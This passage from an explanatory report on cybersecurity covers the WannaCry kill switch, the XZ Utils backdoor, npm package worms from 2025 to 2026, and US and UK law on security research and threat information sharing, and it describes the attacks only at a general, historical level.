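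According to Public Finance's *NHS 'lucky' WannaCry attack happened on a Friday in summer* (2018), the committee concluded that "the NHS was lucky" with the day and the season as well as the kill switch. In winter, hospitals would have had less spare capacity. The Friday timing mainly helped GP surgeries, because most of them close at weekends. By Sunday evening, 3,486 practices had installed the patch, still fewer than half.

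The weekend and the kill switch protected some of the same computers. With the switch working, an unpatched surgery computer started on Monday morning was fairly safe as long as it could reach the switch's web address. Without the switch, the weekend would have been the surgeries' main protection, because a computer that is off cannot catch a worm, and Shaw said that antivirus companies had updated their products by Sunday night. Hospitals would have benefited much less because they run all weekend.

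### Estimates of a world without the switch

Kryptos Logic estimated in December 2017 that without the kill switch the worldwide damage "could have easily reached tens of billions of dollars". The company had counted at least 250 organisations, each of which was worth over $1 billion and had contacted the switch more than 1,000 times. It combined counts like these with losses that companies had disclosed after other attacks. It describes part of the method as "qualitative reasoning" and gives no formula for converting contacts into dollars. It also ran the switch, so it had an interest in a high estimate.

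An estimate based on these data could be too high or too low. The data cover seven months, during which many organisations didn't remove the worm because they saw no effects. If it had been encrypting their files, they would have patched within days, and most of the later contacts would never have happened. But the switch also stopped most newly reached machines from attacking others, so the contacts come from a worm that had largely stopped growing. A figure in the tens of billions of dollars is possible, but the data don't establish it.

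The speed of the outbreak is easier to estimate, at least roughly. About six hours and 36 minutes passed between the first recorded request for the address and its registration. Suppose the worm had disrupted 200,000 machines by then. If it started from a single machine, the number had doubled 17.6 times, or about once every 22 minutes. If the attackers had already infected 1,000 machines when the first request was recorded, the number had doubled only 7.6 times, or about once every 52 minutes.

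At those rates, another half hour would have multiplied the number of victims by 1.5 to 2.5, and two hours by 5 to 40. The worm would have reached ten million machines between 5 and 8 pm, or somewhat later in practice, since growth would have slowed by then. That figure is within the range Hutchins later gave for the worm's total reach. Antivirus updates on Sunday would have come far too late for most computers that were switched on.

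### Who else would have registered the address

Grooten thought that someone "was always bound to register the domain" and that Hutchins was just the first. Wormald made a similar argument to MPs after talking to the National Cyber Security Centre. He said that when such an attack begins, many people in companies and governments look for a technical remedy, and the others stop once one of them finds it. He called this a mixture of luck and "some science". Shaw said that the discovery could have come an hour or a day later.

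Other researchers were certainly close to stopping the worm, but the evidence that they would have done so without Hutchins is weaker than it looks. Darien Huss was reading the same code that afternoon, but Hutchins had already registered the domain when Huss noticed that this stopped the worm, so Huss might not have registered it himself. Matthieu Suiche registered the edited version's domain almost immediately, but by then he knew that doing so would stop the worm.

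A simple model gives a rough estimate of the likely delay. Suppose 20 analysts work independently, and each would take ten hours on average to find and register the address. Suppose also that their times follow an exponential distribution, so an analyst who has not yet succeeded is always equally likely to succeed in the next minute. Each analyst then succeeds at a rate of 1/10 per hour, and the group at a rate of 20 × 1/10 = 2 per hour, so the first success comes after half an hour on average.

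If whoever was first had been away (Hutchins was supposed to be on holiday that week), the other 19 would have needed another 10/19 of an hour on average, or about 32 minutes, with only about a 2% chance of needing more than two hours. On these assumptions, the discovery was nearly certain, and Hutchins brought it forward by about half an hour.

The numbers 20 and 10 are only illustrations, and events suggest they are too optimistic for at least part of the day. If 20 such analysts had been working since the first request at 8:24 am, the chance that nobody would have registered the name by 3 pm was about two in a million. Presumably few people had a sample in the morning, and the search became serious only after large organisations were visibly in trouble. If we instead assume that the chance of registration was constant throughout the period, one registration in 6.6 hours suggests a wait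 of about 6.6 hours for the next. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many more people were looking by mid-afternoon. It also rests on a single event.

The model's other assumptions also fail in ways that mostly lengthen the delay:

- Nobody can succeed in the first few minutes, because an analyst has to get a sample and run it, and a new registration takes time to work. If everyone needs an hour before having any chance, the average for the first success rises from half an hour to an hour and a half.
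- Analysts use similar tools, so they can fail together. In a sandbox that answers every request, WannaCry would simply have exited, and everyone with that set-up might have thought the sample was broken.
- Finding the address is different from registering it. An employee might need permission to buy a domain name that belongs to an attack. Many would have put the address on a blocklist instead, which would not have stopped the worm.
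- The new owner also needed servers that could survive the floods of traffic that began the next morning. Hutchins already had them.

Somebody else would probably have registered the address that evening, perhaps within an hour or two, so the discovery was less remarkable than the story of an accidental hero suggests. The timing still mattered a great deal, because a worm that doubles every 22 to 52 minutes could have gone from a few hundred thousand victims to several million during that delay.

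Hutchins's speed was only partly luck. Mackenzie called the domain registration a "lucky break", while Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, insisted that "this was no accident" because he was doing his normal work. It was lucky that someone who routinely registered such domains and had servers ready started looking at 2:30 rather than at 5.

### The error that made it possible

Analysts could only find a weakness that existed, however many of them were looking. Wormald acknowledged that there could be a case in which none of them finds anything. In the model, all 20 analysts would then have a success rate of zero, and adding another thousand would not help.

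The weakness existed because WannaCry's author made a mistake. Hutchins and Kryptos Logic believed the check was a test for sandboxes. If so, the worm could have checked several random domain names, as Necurs did, which would have left no single name to register. It would have been even easier to leave the check out, since the worm did not need it to spread or encrypt files.

Defenders also had no reason to expect a mistake this useful. None of the major worms before WannaCry, from Morris's to Conficker, had a switch that an outsider could use to stop new infections almost everywhere at once. Code Red's date check stopped its spread, but nobody could trigger the check early. Without WannaCry's mistake, defenders would have had to rely on patching, blocking the file-sharing port, antivirus updates and switching computers off. These measures work, but most organisations were only starting on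 them when the worm was near its peak.

Another researcher would probably have stopped WannaCry a few hours later at most if Hutchins had not, but without the error nobody would have stopped it quickly. The worm would have spread until it ran short of vulnerable machines, and Microsoft's patch, released two months earlier, would have done most to limit the damage. Because that patch existed, WannaCry was not a zero-day attack in the normal sense of the term, although Shaw called it one. Kryptos Logic thought the most frightening possibility was a release before the patch, when every Windows computer with the flaw would have been open to the worm.

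Six weeks later, the NotPetya worm used the same exploit, along with stolen passwords, but nobody could stop it everywhere by registering an address. Researchers found that a file with a particular name would protect a computer, but somebody had to put it on each machine separately. Kryptos Logic lists losses of $200 million to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, at least $300 million at FedEx and $135 million in revenue at the drug company Merck. Smart told MPs that some companies had to rebuild their entire IT systems. Luck helped Maersk only with the recovery. NotPetya had wiped nearly all the servers that held the company's directory of users and computers, and these servers were one another's backups. A single server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived, and Maersk used its copy to rebuild the network.

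## Independent researchers and chance finds after WannaCry, 2017 to 2026

FBI agents arrested Marcus Hutchins at Las Vegas airport in August 2017, less than three months after he had stopped WannaCry. He had been at a hacker conference and was about to fly home to England. The FBI at first gave no reason, and *Why the FBI Arrested the Hero Who Stopped the WannaCry Attacks* (Roberts, 2017) describes fears that agents had targeted him over his WannaCry research. In court papers released that afternoon, prosecutors instead accused him of creating and selling Kronos, a program that stole banking passwords, in 2014 and 2015.

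Hutchins at first pleaded not guilty and could not leave the United States for almost two years. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reports that in April 2019 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to making, selling or advertising illegal wiretapping devices. Prosecutors dropped most of the other charges, but he still faced up to ten years in prison for his work on Kronos and another piece of malware, UPAS Kit.

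On 26 July 2019, Judge J.P. Stadtmueller sentenced Hutchins to time served and a year of supervised release, with no fine. The judge said that stopping WannaCry was far more consequential than the two programs Hutchins had written. He also took into account that Hutchins had accepted responsibility and, in the judge's words, had "turned the corner" before the case began (Moreno, 2019, *No prison for British cyber expert in malware case*).

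According to Courthouse News, the judge cited estimates that the kill switch had prevented billions of infections. That is far too high, since even Hutchins's own upper figure is 16 million machines. The harm from Kronos was just as hard to measure, and the prosecutor told the court he could not easily put a number on the losses. The judge was probably still right that the kill switch's benefit outweighed that harm, because WannaCry had closed emergency rooms within hours.

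It was also partly chance that Hutchins was free to find the kill switch in May 2017. His offences involving Kronos dated from two years before the outbreak, so agents could in principle have arrested him earlier. Somebody else would then have had to find the kill switch, probably some hours later.

### What the law allows researchers to do

Registering an unused domain name is an ordinary purchase, and running a sinkhole does not involve entering anyone's computer. Much other defensive work does, such as testing whether a stranger's server has a flaw, looking inside a criminal's command server, or sending infected machines an instruction to remove the malware. Each of these can break a law against unauthorised access, whatever the researcher's motive.

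In the United States that law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of the laws cited in the indictment against Hutchins. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to charge someone against the specialists' advice.

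The policy gives researchers limited protection. Because it is not a statute, a later administration can replace it, just as this policy replaced one from 2014. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it doesn't affect civil claims, so a company embarrassed by a researcher can still sue. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) adds that some state laws against hacking are even broader than the federal one. The definition also seems to fit someone who looks for flaws in a product better than someone who breaks into a botnet's command server to identify its victims.

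British researchers have less protection. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computer material or modification of it, and contains no defence for security research. Supporters of reform have tried to add one to several bills, and the CyberUp Campaign, which represents some of them, lists a series of withdrawn amendments up to February 2026. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had already promised a statutory defence in December 2025 and said of researchers that "we should be welcoming them and their work", Computer Weekly reported. The King's Speech of May 2026 included the reform in a National Security Bill.

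People briefed on the proposal told The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* how narrow it was:

- It would cover only the scanning of systems that face the internet.
- The researcher would have to stop on finding a flaw, without checking that it was real.
- Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the country's security workforce.
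- They would have to do the work personally, and the proposal did not address scanning by AI tools.

Entering an attacker's server would remain a crime. The government reportedly fears that a wider defence would give criminals an excuse. That is a reasonable concern, but Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and according to The Record none has reported trouble convicting criminals as a result. For now British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

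The law had not changed by December 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Neither country's rules would have stopped Hutchins from buying the WannaCry domain name. But he also routinely looked for weaknesses he could use to take control of a botnet, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised him against exploiting them. If the law discourages such work, fewer people will be looking when the next worm appears, and a quick discovery will depend more on luck.

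### BlueKeep, the worm that did not come

In May 2019, many security researchers expected another WannaCry. Microsoft had just patched BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service that an attacker could exploit without a password. Help Net Security's *BlueKeep RDP flaw* credits the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with discovering the flaw and reporting it to Microsoft. Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019) warned that malware could use the flaw to spread from computer to computer, as WannaCry had.

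Robert Graham of Errata Security scanned the internet and found nearly a million machines vulnerable to BlueKeep, not counting those inside company networks. He expected a worm, and in *Almost One Million Vulnerable to BlueKeep Vuln (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) he wrote of what would happen "when the worm hits". Owners patched about 5,200 machines a day in June, but only about 830 a day in the first three weeks of July. By 23 July, 81% of the machines exposed at the end of May were still vulnerable, according to Bitsight's *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems*.

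The first known large-scale attacks came to light in the autumn. On 2 November the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that computers had begun to crash in his network of honeypots, which are decoys that exist only to attract attacks. He shared a record of one machine's memory with Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer. The company's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) shows that a type of memory block that normally appears fewer than 100 times appeared more than 19,000 times, because the attackers had flooded the memory to make their exploit work. Their code matched an exploit published in September in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. It installed a program that used the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency, and it did not copy itself.

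Beaumont found the attacks with decoys he had set up on his own initiative to catch them, so the discovery owed little to chance. Paid monitoring had also picked up signs of the attacks. Microsoft had begun detecting the published exploit in early September, and its data showed crashes of the remote desktop service rising from 10 to 100 a day after the exploit came out. Microsoft then worked with Beaumont and Hutchins to confirm the cause. Without Beaumont, Microsoft's customers would still have had protection, but the public would probably have learned of the attacks later.

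It is harder to explain why no worm followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ignore BlueKeep's Damp Squib, People Must Patch Faster* attributes this to the difficulty of exploiting the flaw, and the crashes support that explanation. But an unreliable exploit slows a worm and does not necessarily stop it. WannaCry's exploit also needed several attempts on each machine, and Blaster spread widely while crashing many of the machines it attacked.

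Kryptos Logic suggested that attackers were holding back. A worm gives away the exploit to everyone and prompts owners to patch, so anyone who releases one has "essentially one shot". A criminal who wants money can do better by quietly breaking into selected machines. This explains profit-seeking attackers well, but it would also have applied to EternalBlue, which somebody still used in a worm.

The most important difference from 2017 may be that nobody leaked a finished exploit the way the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue. Microsoft published no technical details, so attackers had to work backwards from the patch. Several researchers, including Hutchins, wrote working exploits and kept them private. The Metasploit version appeared almost four months after the patch and was unstable. For most of 2019, a worm would have required one of the few people with both the skill to write the exploit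 and a reason to release it indiscriminately.

Patching explains very little, because more than 245,000 systems were still vulnerable a year and a half after the disclosure, according to Security Affairs. That is more machines than WannaCry is thought to have disrupted before Hutchins acted. The researchers' restraint probably gave defenders some time, but after September the defenders were relying mostly on the choices of strangers.

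### XZ Utils and half a second

The most serious near miss of the following years began in XZ Utils, a set of free data compression tools included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and unpaid. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful work. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He did, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

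In February 2024, Jia Tan published a release containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. The malicious code was in files that looked like damaged compression test files. Jia Tan added the instruction that activated this code only to the packaged release, so anyone reading the project's public source code would not have seen the instruction. When certain Linux distributions built the package, the instruction extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the finished library.

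The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not use XZ Utils, but some distributions had modified it to work with another system component, which loaded the XZ library. The backdoor could therefore alter SSH while it was running and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the server without logging in. It was not a worm, but its owner could have used it to enter a very large number of servers, or to start a worm on them.

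Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was measuring small differences in the speed of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, when he noticed that failed SSH logins were using too much processor time. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the extra time to the XZ library and remembered an odd memory warning from a test a few weeks earlier. On 29 March he published his findings on a security mailing list, and distributions withdrew the two affected releases within hours.

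Microsoft employed Freund, but not to look for backdoors in Linux, so he found this one by chance. His habits made the discovery more likely, since few people would notice a half-second delay and fewer would look for the cause. He said that finding it had taken many coincidences. The attackers also made an error that helped him, because their code ran slow operations every time SSH started.

It is much less clear than with WannaCry that someone else would soon have found the problem. The backdoor had produced memory warnings for other people too. Richard Jones, who worked on the Fedora distribution, had even worked with Jia Tan to get rid of them, without suspecting the cause. The March 2024 release fixed the warnings, so one of the few visible symptoms was disappearing.

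The affected releases had reached mainly test versions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions. Jia Tan was pressing Fedora and Ubuntu to include them in their next stable versions, due in April. If Freund had been busy with something else that month, the backdoor could plausibly have reached millions of servers before anyone noticed. A large incident involving several of those servers might then have led investigators to it, but a careful attacker could have used it sparingly for years. Freund's discovery is probably the clearest case since 1988 of one person's luck making a large difference.

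### Shai-Hulud

Shared software also gave worms a new way to spread. JavaScript developers rarely write all their own code. They download ready-made components, called packages, from npm, a registry unrelated to those for domain names. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that also hosts developers' source code, runs npm. A typical program depends on hundreds of packages written by people its developer has never met.

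A package worm spreads by inserting itself into these components. The first large one, in September 2025, took its name from the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*:

1. A developer, or an automated system that builds software, installs an infected package. npm runs a script that comes with it.
2. The script searches the computer for passwords and access tokens, which are long codes that let programs use an account.
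3. It publishes what it finds on GitHub, under the victim's own account, where anybody can read it.
4. If it finds a token for npm, it adds itself to other packages the victim maintains and publishes them as new versions.
5. Other developers install those versions, and the cycle repeats.

The worm used its victims' own permissions instead of a software flaw such as BlueKeep, so no patch could remove it. Its speed depended on how many packages each victim maintained and how soon other people installed the new versions.

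Daniel Pereira, a software engineer, was among the first to warn publicly about the worm, on 15 September, about a day after the first infected package appeared. Security companies that monitor npm then traced the rest. Their early lists had fewer than 200 packages, but GitHub eventually removed more than 500. It also blocked uploads that contained recognisable parts of the worm. GitHub controlled the npm registry, the only route by which the worm spread, so it did not have to persuade dozens of internet providers to filter traffic.

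GitHub then announced that it would abolish the long-lived tokens the worm had stolen. Maintainers would have to confirm a release with a second proof of identity, use tokens that expired within days, or let their build system obtain a temporary credential for each release. The old tokens were to stop working on 9 December.

The second outbreak came on 24 November, two weeks before that deadline. This version ran before the installation finished, so it could infect a computer even if the installation failed. If it could neither steal credentials nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files. It reached roughly 800 packages, including some from the software companies Zapier and Postman. The security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 GitHub repositories containing stolen data. The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet later linked the theft of about $8.5 million from its customers to credentials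 exposed in this outbreak.

Paid monitoring detected the November worm within hours. Aikido, one of the companies that automatically inspect new packages, also found a mistake that had limited the damage. Some infected packages contained the small program meant to start the worm but lacked the worm itself. Nobody knows how many infections this prevented, but a package without the worm could not steal anything or infect other packages.

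### The package attacks of 2026

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Many build systems ran Trivy automatically and gave it access to their credentials. The group used stolen npm tokens to release CanisterWorm, which spread through several dozen packages. The worm fetched its instructions from a program on a blockchain network, so defenders had no domain name that a registrar could redirect to a sinkhole. Removing the infected packages still worked, because the worm depended on npm to spread.

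Days later, the same group got into LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. It had tens of millions of downloads a month. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys. These versions did not copy themselves into other packages, so this was not a worm.

A fault in the malicious code exposed it. The second version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts. That file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the company FutureSearch, was using a coding tool that had installed LiteLLM without his asking. When his machine froze, he investigated with the help of Anthropic's Claude and published a warning. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, blocked LiteLLM the same day.

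The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought that without the fault the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. A delay of hours or a day seems more likely, because security companies were already following TeamPCP after the attack on Trivy and were inspecting new packages for similar code. With so many downloads, even that delay could have exposed the credentials of thousands more organisations.

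In May 2026 another descendant of Shai-Hulud infected TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within minutes. TanStack already used the temporary credentials that GitHub had recommended, but the attackers got their own code into its build system and took one while it was valid. Although GitHub's reform had made stolen tokens less useful, a worm could still publish from inside a system with permission to do so.

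### Whether detection has improved

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Paid monitoring or chance | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Andres Freund | Chance, helped by slow code | 34 days |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Daniel Pereira and other developers | Mostly chance, then paid monitoring | About a day |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Aikido and other security companies | Paid monitoring | Hours |
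| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Callum McMahon | Chance, through an error in the code | About an hour |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A researcher at the security company StepSecurity | Paid monitoring | About 20 minutes |

The times have fallen sharply, and for package worms the improvement is probably real. Several companies now compete to inspect new packages as they appear, and they publish what they find because it advertises their products. Discovery therefore depends less on any one person. A week before the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, for example, one developer discovered malicious code in some very popular npm packages because it broke a build, but Aikido's monitoring also detected it independently.

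The attacks also differ in how easy they were to notice. A package worm has to publish many new versions quickly, and each one gives a scanner another chance to recognise it. The XZ backdoor came in two releases from a trusted maintainer and did nothing visible on most computers. None of the later cases tested whether paid monitoring would catch a backdoor like this. The table can only include attacks that somebody found, so a better-written backdoor from the same years could still be in use.

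Automatic installation also limits how much faster detection can help. McMahon never chose to install LiteLLM, and many build systems fetch a new version within minutes of its release. Some developers now set their tools to wait several days before accepting one. This gives the scanners time to work and does little harm, except when the new version fixes an urgent flaw. Waiting would have protected them from all the package worms described here, but not from the XZ backdoor, which was public for almost five weeks before Freund noticed the delay it caused.

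## Bodies for sharing warnings, 1998 to 2026

Freund, Pereira and McMahon made their warnings public. A bank or hospital that finds an intruder in its network rarely wants to do that. In the United States, it can instead tell an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings.

### What an ISAC does with a warning

Suppose a bank notices that several of its computers keep contacting an unfamiliar internet address.

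1. The bank's security staff send the address to the financial sector's ISAC, perhaps with a copy of the program responsible.
2. The ISAC's analysts compare the report with others and remove anything that identifies the bank.
3. They give the warning a colour that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. Red restricts it to the people who received it, amber to their organisations and any clients who need it, and green to the wider security community. A fourth label, clear, lets anyone publish it.
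4. They send the warning to members by email, through a private website, or as a data file that security software can load automatically.
5. Members search their own records for the address and usually block it.

A member that blocked the address of WannaCry's kill switch would have lost the kill switch's protection. An analyst who understood the worm could have added a note to the alert telling members not to block the address, but even Hutchins and his colleagues took hours to be sure what it did.

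An ISAC is therefore more useful before an outbreak, when it can tell members that attackers have started exploiting a particular flaw. It can also help against an intruder who spends weeks moving from one bank to the next.

### Why companies hold back

A company that reports an attack loses some control over who knows about it. Customers who sue may demand the report as evidence, and a regulator may open an investigation. Competitors who exchange information must also consider antitrust law, which forbids them to coordinate on matters such as prices. If the news leaks, the company's reputation suffers.

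Even a company with no such worries has a reason to take warnings without giving any. Say an ISAC has 200 members, and a warning costs the sender $10,000 in staff time and legal review but saves each of the other members $500. One warning then saves the others $99,500 in total but the sender nothing. If every member sends one warning a year, each ends up $89,500 better off. But a member that stops sending still receives everyone else's warnings and keeps its $10,000. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) used a formal model to reach a similar result. Sharing can make security cheaper for everyone, but without some further incentive companies will tend to rely on each other's efforts.

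Small groups have less trouble with this, because members can see who contributes. For example, most early members of the Conficker group already knew each other. An ISAC with thousands of members can't rely on that.

### From the 1998 directive to the 2015 Act

In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power companies and telephone networks, to set up a centre for exchanging warnings with each other and the government. Financial companies opened the first Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) in 1999, and technology companies soon founded the IT-ISAC. The Multi-State ISAC, for state and local governments, followed in 2003. Membership was voluntary, so the government had no more power over these companies than CERT had over the administrators it advised.

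Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act came in the aftermath of attacks such as the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It protects companies that share threat information with the government and, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains, with each other. The Act has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created three years later as the main civilian cyber security agency.

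| Reason to hold back | What the 2015 Act does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Shields companies from suits over the sharing itself, if they use designated government channels | Suits over the break-in |
| Regulators | Stops them from using the shared information against the company | Anything they learn in another way |
| Antitrust law | Exempts the exchange of threat information | Agreements on prices and other business matters |
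| Publicity | Exempts the information from freedom of information requests | Leaks |
| Relying on others' warnings | Nothing | The whole problem |

In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that let computers automatically send each other suspicious addresses and similar data.

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021. Its first partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and large telephone companies. They were a sensible choice for dealing with worms because such companies write patches or can filter traffic for millions of customers, whereas a bank that receives a warning can mostly protect only itself. In January 2025 CISA published a voluntary playbook that explained how JCDC partners could report incidents and flaws in AI systems, what legal protections applied and what the agency would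 do with a report.

The UK relied more on a single platform, which the government opened in 2013 and the National Cyber Security Centre later ran. Members from different sectors could post and discuss warnings there, and that is how Hutchins learned of the WannaCry outbreak. In a body for hospitals alone, the same posts would have first reached other hospitals, few of which employed anyone who routinely registered botnet domains. A shared platform shows a problem to more kinds of people, so a chance discovery is more likely. Leaks are also more likely, which may be why companies prefer smaller groups for their most sensitive reports.

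### Evidence on whether sharing works

The US government's automated exchange has a poor record. By mid-2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up to receive data, but only six, or about 3%, were contributing any. This is roughly what one would expect when members can rely on others to contribute. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of shared data had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and linked this to a major contributor that had stopped using the exchange, which suggests that most of the data had come from a single participant.

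Volume is a crude measure, though, because an ISAC that circulates one timely warning about a new exploit may do more good than a feed with a million old addresses. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure the quality of shared data more directly. It studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious domain names. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58% of the names when the group listed them, so much of the work duplicated what others had done. Among names connected with the pandemic, which was the group's subject, only 25% had already been flagged. Pandemic-related names made up less than 4% of the list, because the group's automatic quality checks favoured names that other systems had already flagged.

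*A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, supports the case for sharing. It compared two companies that sold information about attackers and found that their data on the 22 groups both tracked overlapped by no more than 4% on average. If even specialists see such different parts of the same attacks, a company that relies on its own observations will miss most of them. Together, the studies suggest that sharing adds most when members report what they have seen themselves, and little when they pass on what is already circulating.

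Nobody has shown how many attacks sharing has prevented. CNAS argues that the 2015 Act has "demonstrably strengthened" American defences because its protections gave companies the confidence to share. Two lapses of the Act provide a rough test of that claim. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange intelligence about attackers. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the Act lacked a long-term renewal.

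If fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle, sharing should have dropped sharply during the first lapse, but that lapse lasted only six weeks and a Senate bill proposed to cover it retroactively. Daniel's members had also decided to share long before. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, which would be hard for him to observe. The lapses count against the claim that existing networks would collapse without the Act, but they provide little evidence about companies that had not yet joined one.

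Sceptics can also point out that Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry all used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and that most of their victims needed staff, time or newer computers more than another warning. This objection is largely right about those outbreaks. But warnings help most when recipients can act on them and do not already know the information, so the objection applies less well to the Morris worm, when news of the finger flaw travelled slowly, or to Conficker, when the registries needed new lists of domain names to block.

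### Laws and budgets in December 2026

The 2015 Act was still in force in early December 2026, but only under a temporary extension. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a spending bill had moved its expiry to 11 December. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House of Representatives had introduced another spending bill on 8 December, which would extend both the Act and government funding until 19 March 2027.

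Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 industry groups asked for ten years, and the Trump administration has also asked for a straightforward extension. The main opponent is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants the renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, because he is angry at the agency CISA over its earlier work on disinformation. Gary Peters, a Democratic colleague, has accused him of confusing the agency with the Act. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to lead the committee in 2027, after the Democrats take control of the Senate. She has co-sponsored a ten-year extension with no other changes, so a long renewal looks more likely than it has for some time.

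A law requiring companies to report attacks would do more to address those that take warnings but share none. Congress passed such a law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The White House began reviewing the text on 1 October 2026.

CISA also has fewer people to receive reports. It lost about 1,000 of its roughly 3,400 staff during 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then the head of its cyber security division, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was working to rebuild its staff. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from CISA. He has also noticed that NIST, the federal standards institute, now adds explanatory detail for only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He attributes both changes to lower staffing and budgets. CISA can still give orders to civilian federal agencies, and in June 2026 it gave them as little as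 three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. No comparable order applies to private companies in general.

#### The Multi-State ISAC

The federal government used to fund much of the Multi-State ISAC's work, and state and local governments could join free. CISA cut about $10 million from its support in March 2025 and ended the funding agreement that September. The centre then began charging for membership. Small towns and school districts are the members most likely to drop out over a fee, and they have the fewest security staff. The centre was still operating in September 2026, when its parent body, the Center for Internet Security (2026), announced a trial in which some state and local organisations would use OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses. The trial may help the organisations that take part, but it does not replace warning thousands of members about an attack.

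#### The CVE catalogue

Warnings also depend on shared names for software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number; BlueKeep, for example, is CVE-2019-0708. Without these numbers, an administrator who receives three alerts may not be able to tell whether they concern three flaws or one.

The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE catalogue under a government contract. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding would run out the next day. Security teams all over the world use the catalogue, and most of them learned of the problem only hours before the contract was due to expire. If the contract had lapsed, the existing entries would have remained available, but new flaws might soon have gone without numbers, or received different ones from different organisations. Within about a day, CISA extended the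 contract for eleven months. Members of the catalogue's board responded to the funding warning by announcing a foundation meant to give it more than one source of money. The CVE system was still in use in July 2026.

### ANCHOR-CI and private conversation

Telling a room of competitors and officials how badly an attack went is harder than sending an ISAC a suspicious address. From 2006, American companies could hold such conversations under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025 and set up a successor about 15 months later, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

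Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four types of council: those for a single sector, for threats that affect several sectors, for industries outside any sector, and for the problems of one region. The framework has an initial term of two years. Andersen pointed out that CIPAC's charter never explicitly covered cyber security, and he wanted the new body to include companies that had no clear place in the old one.

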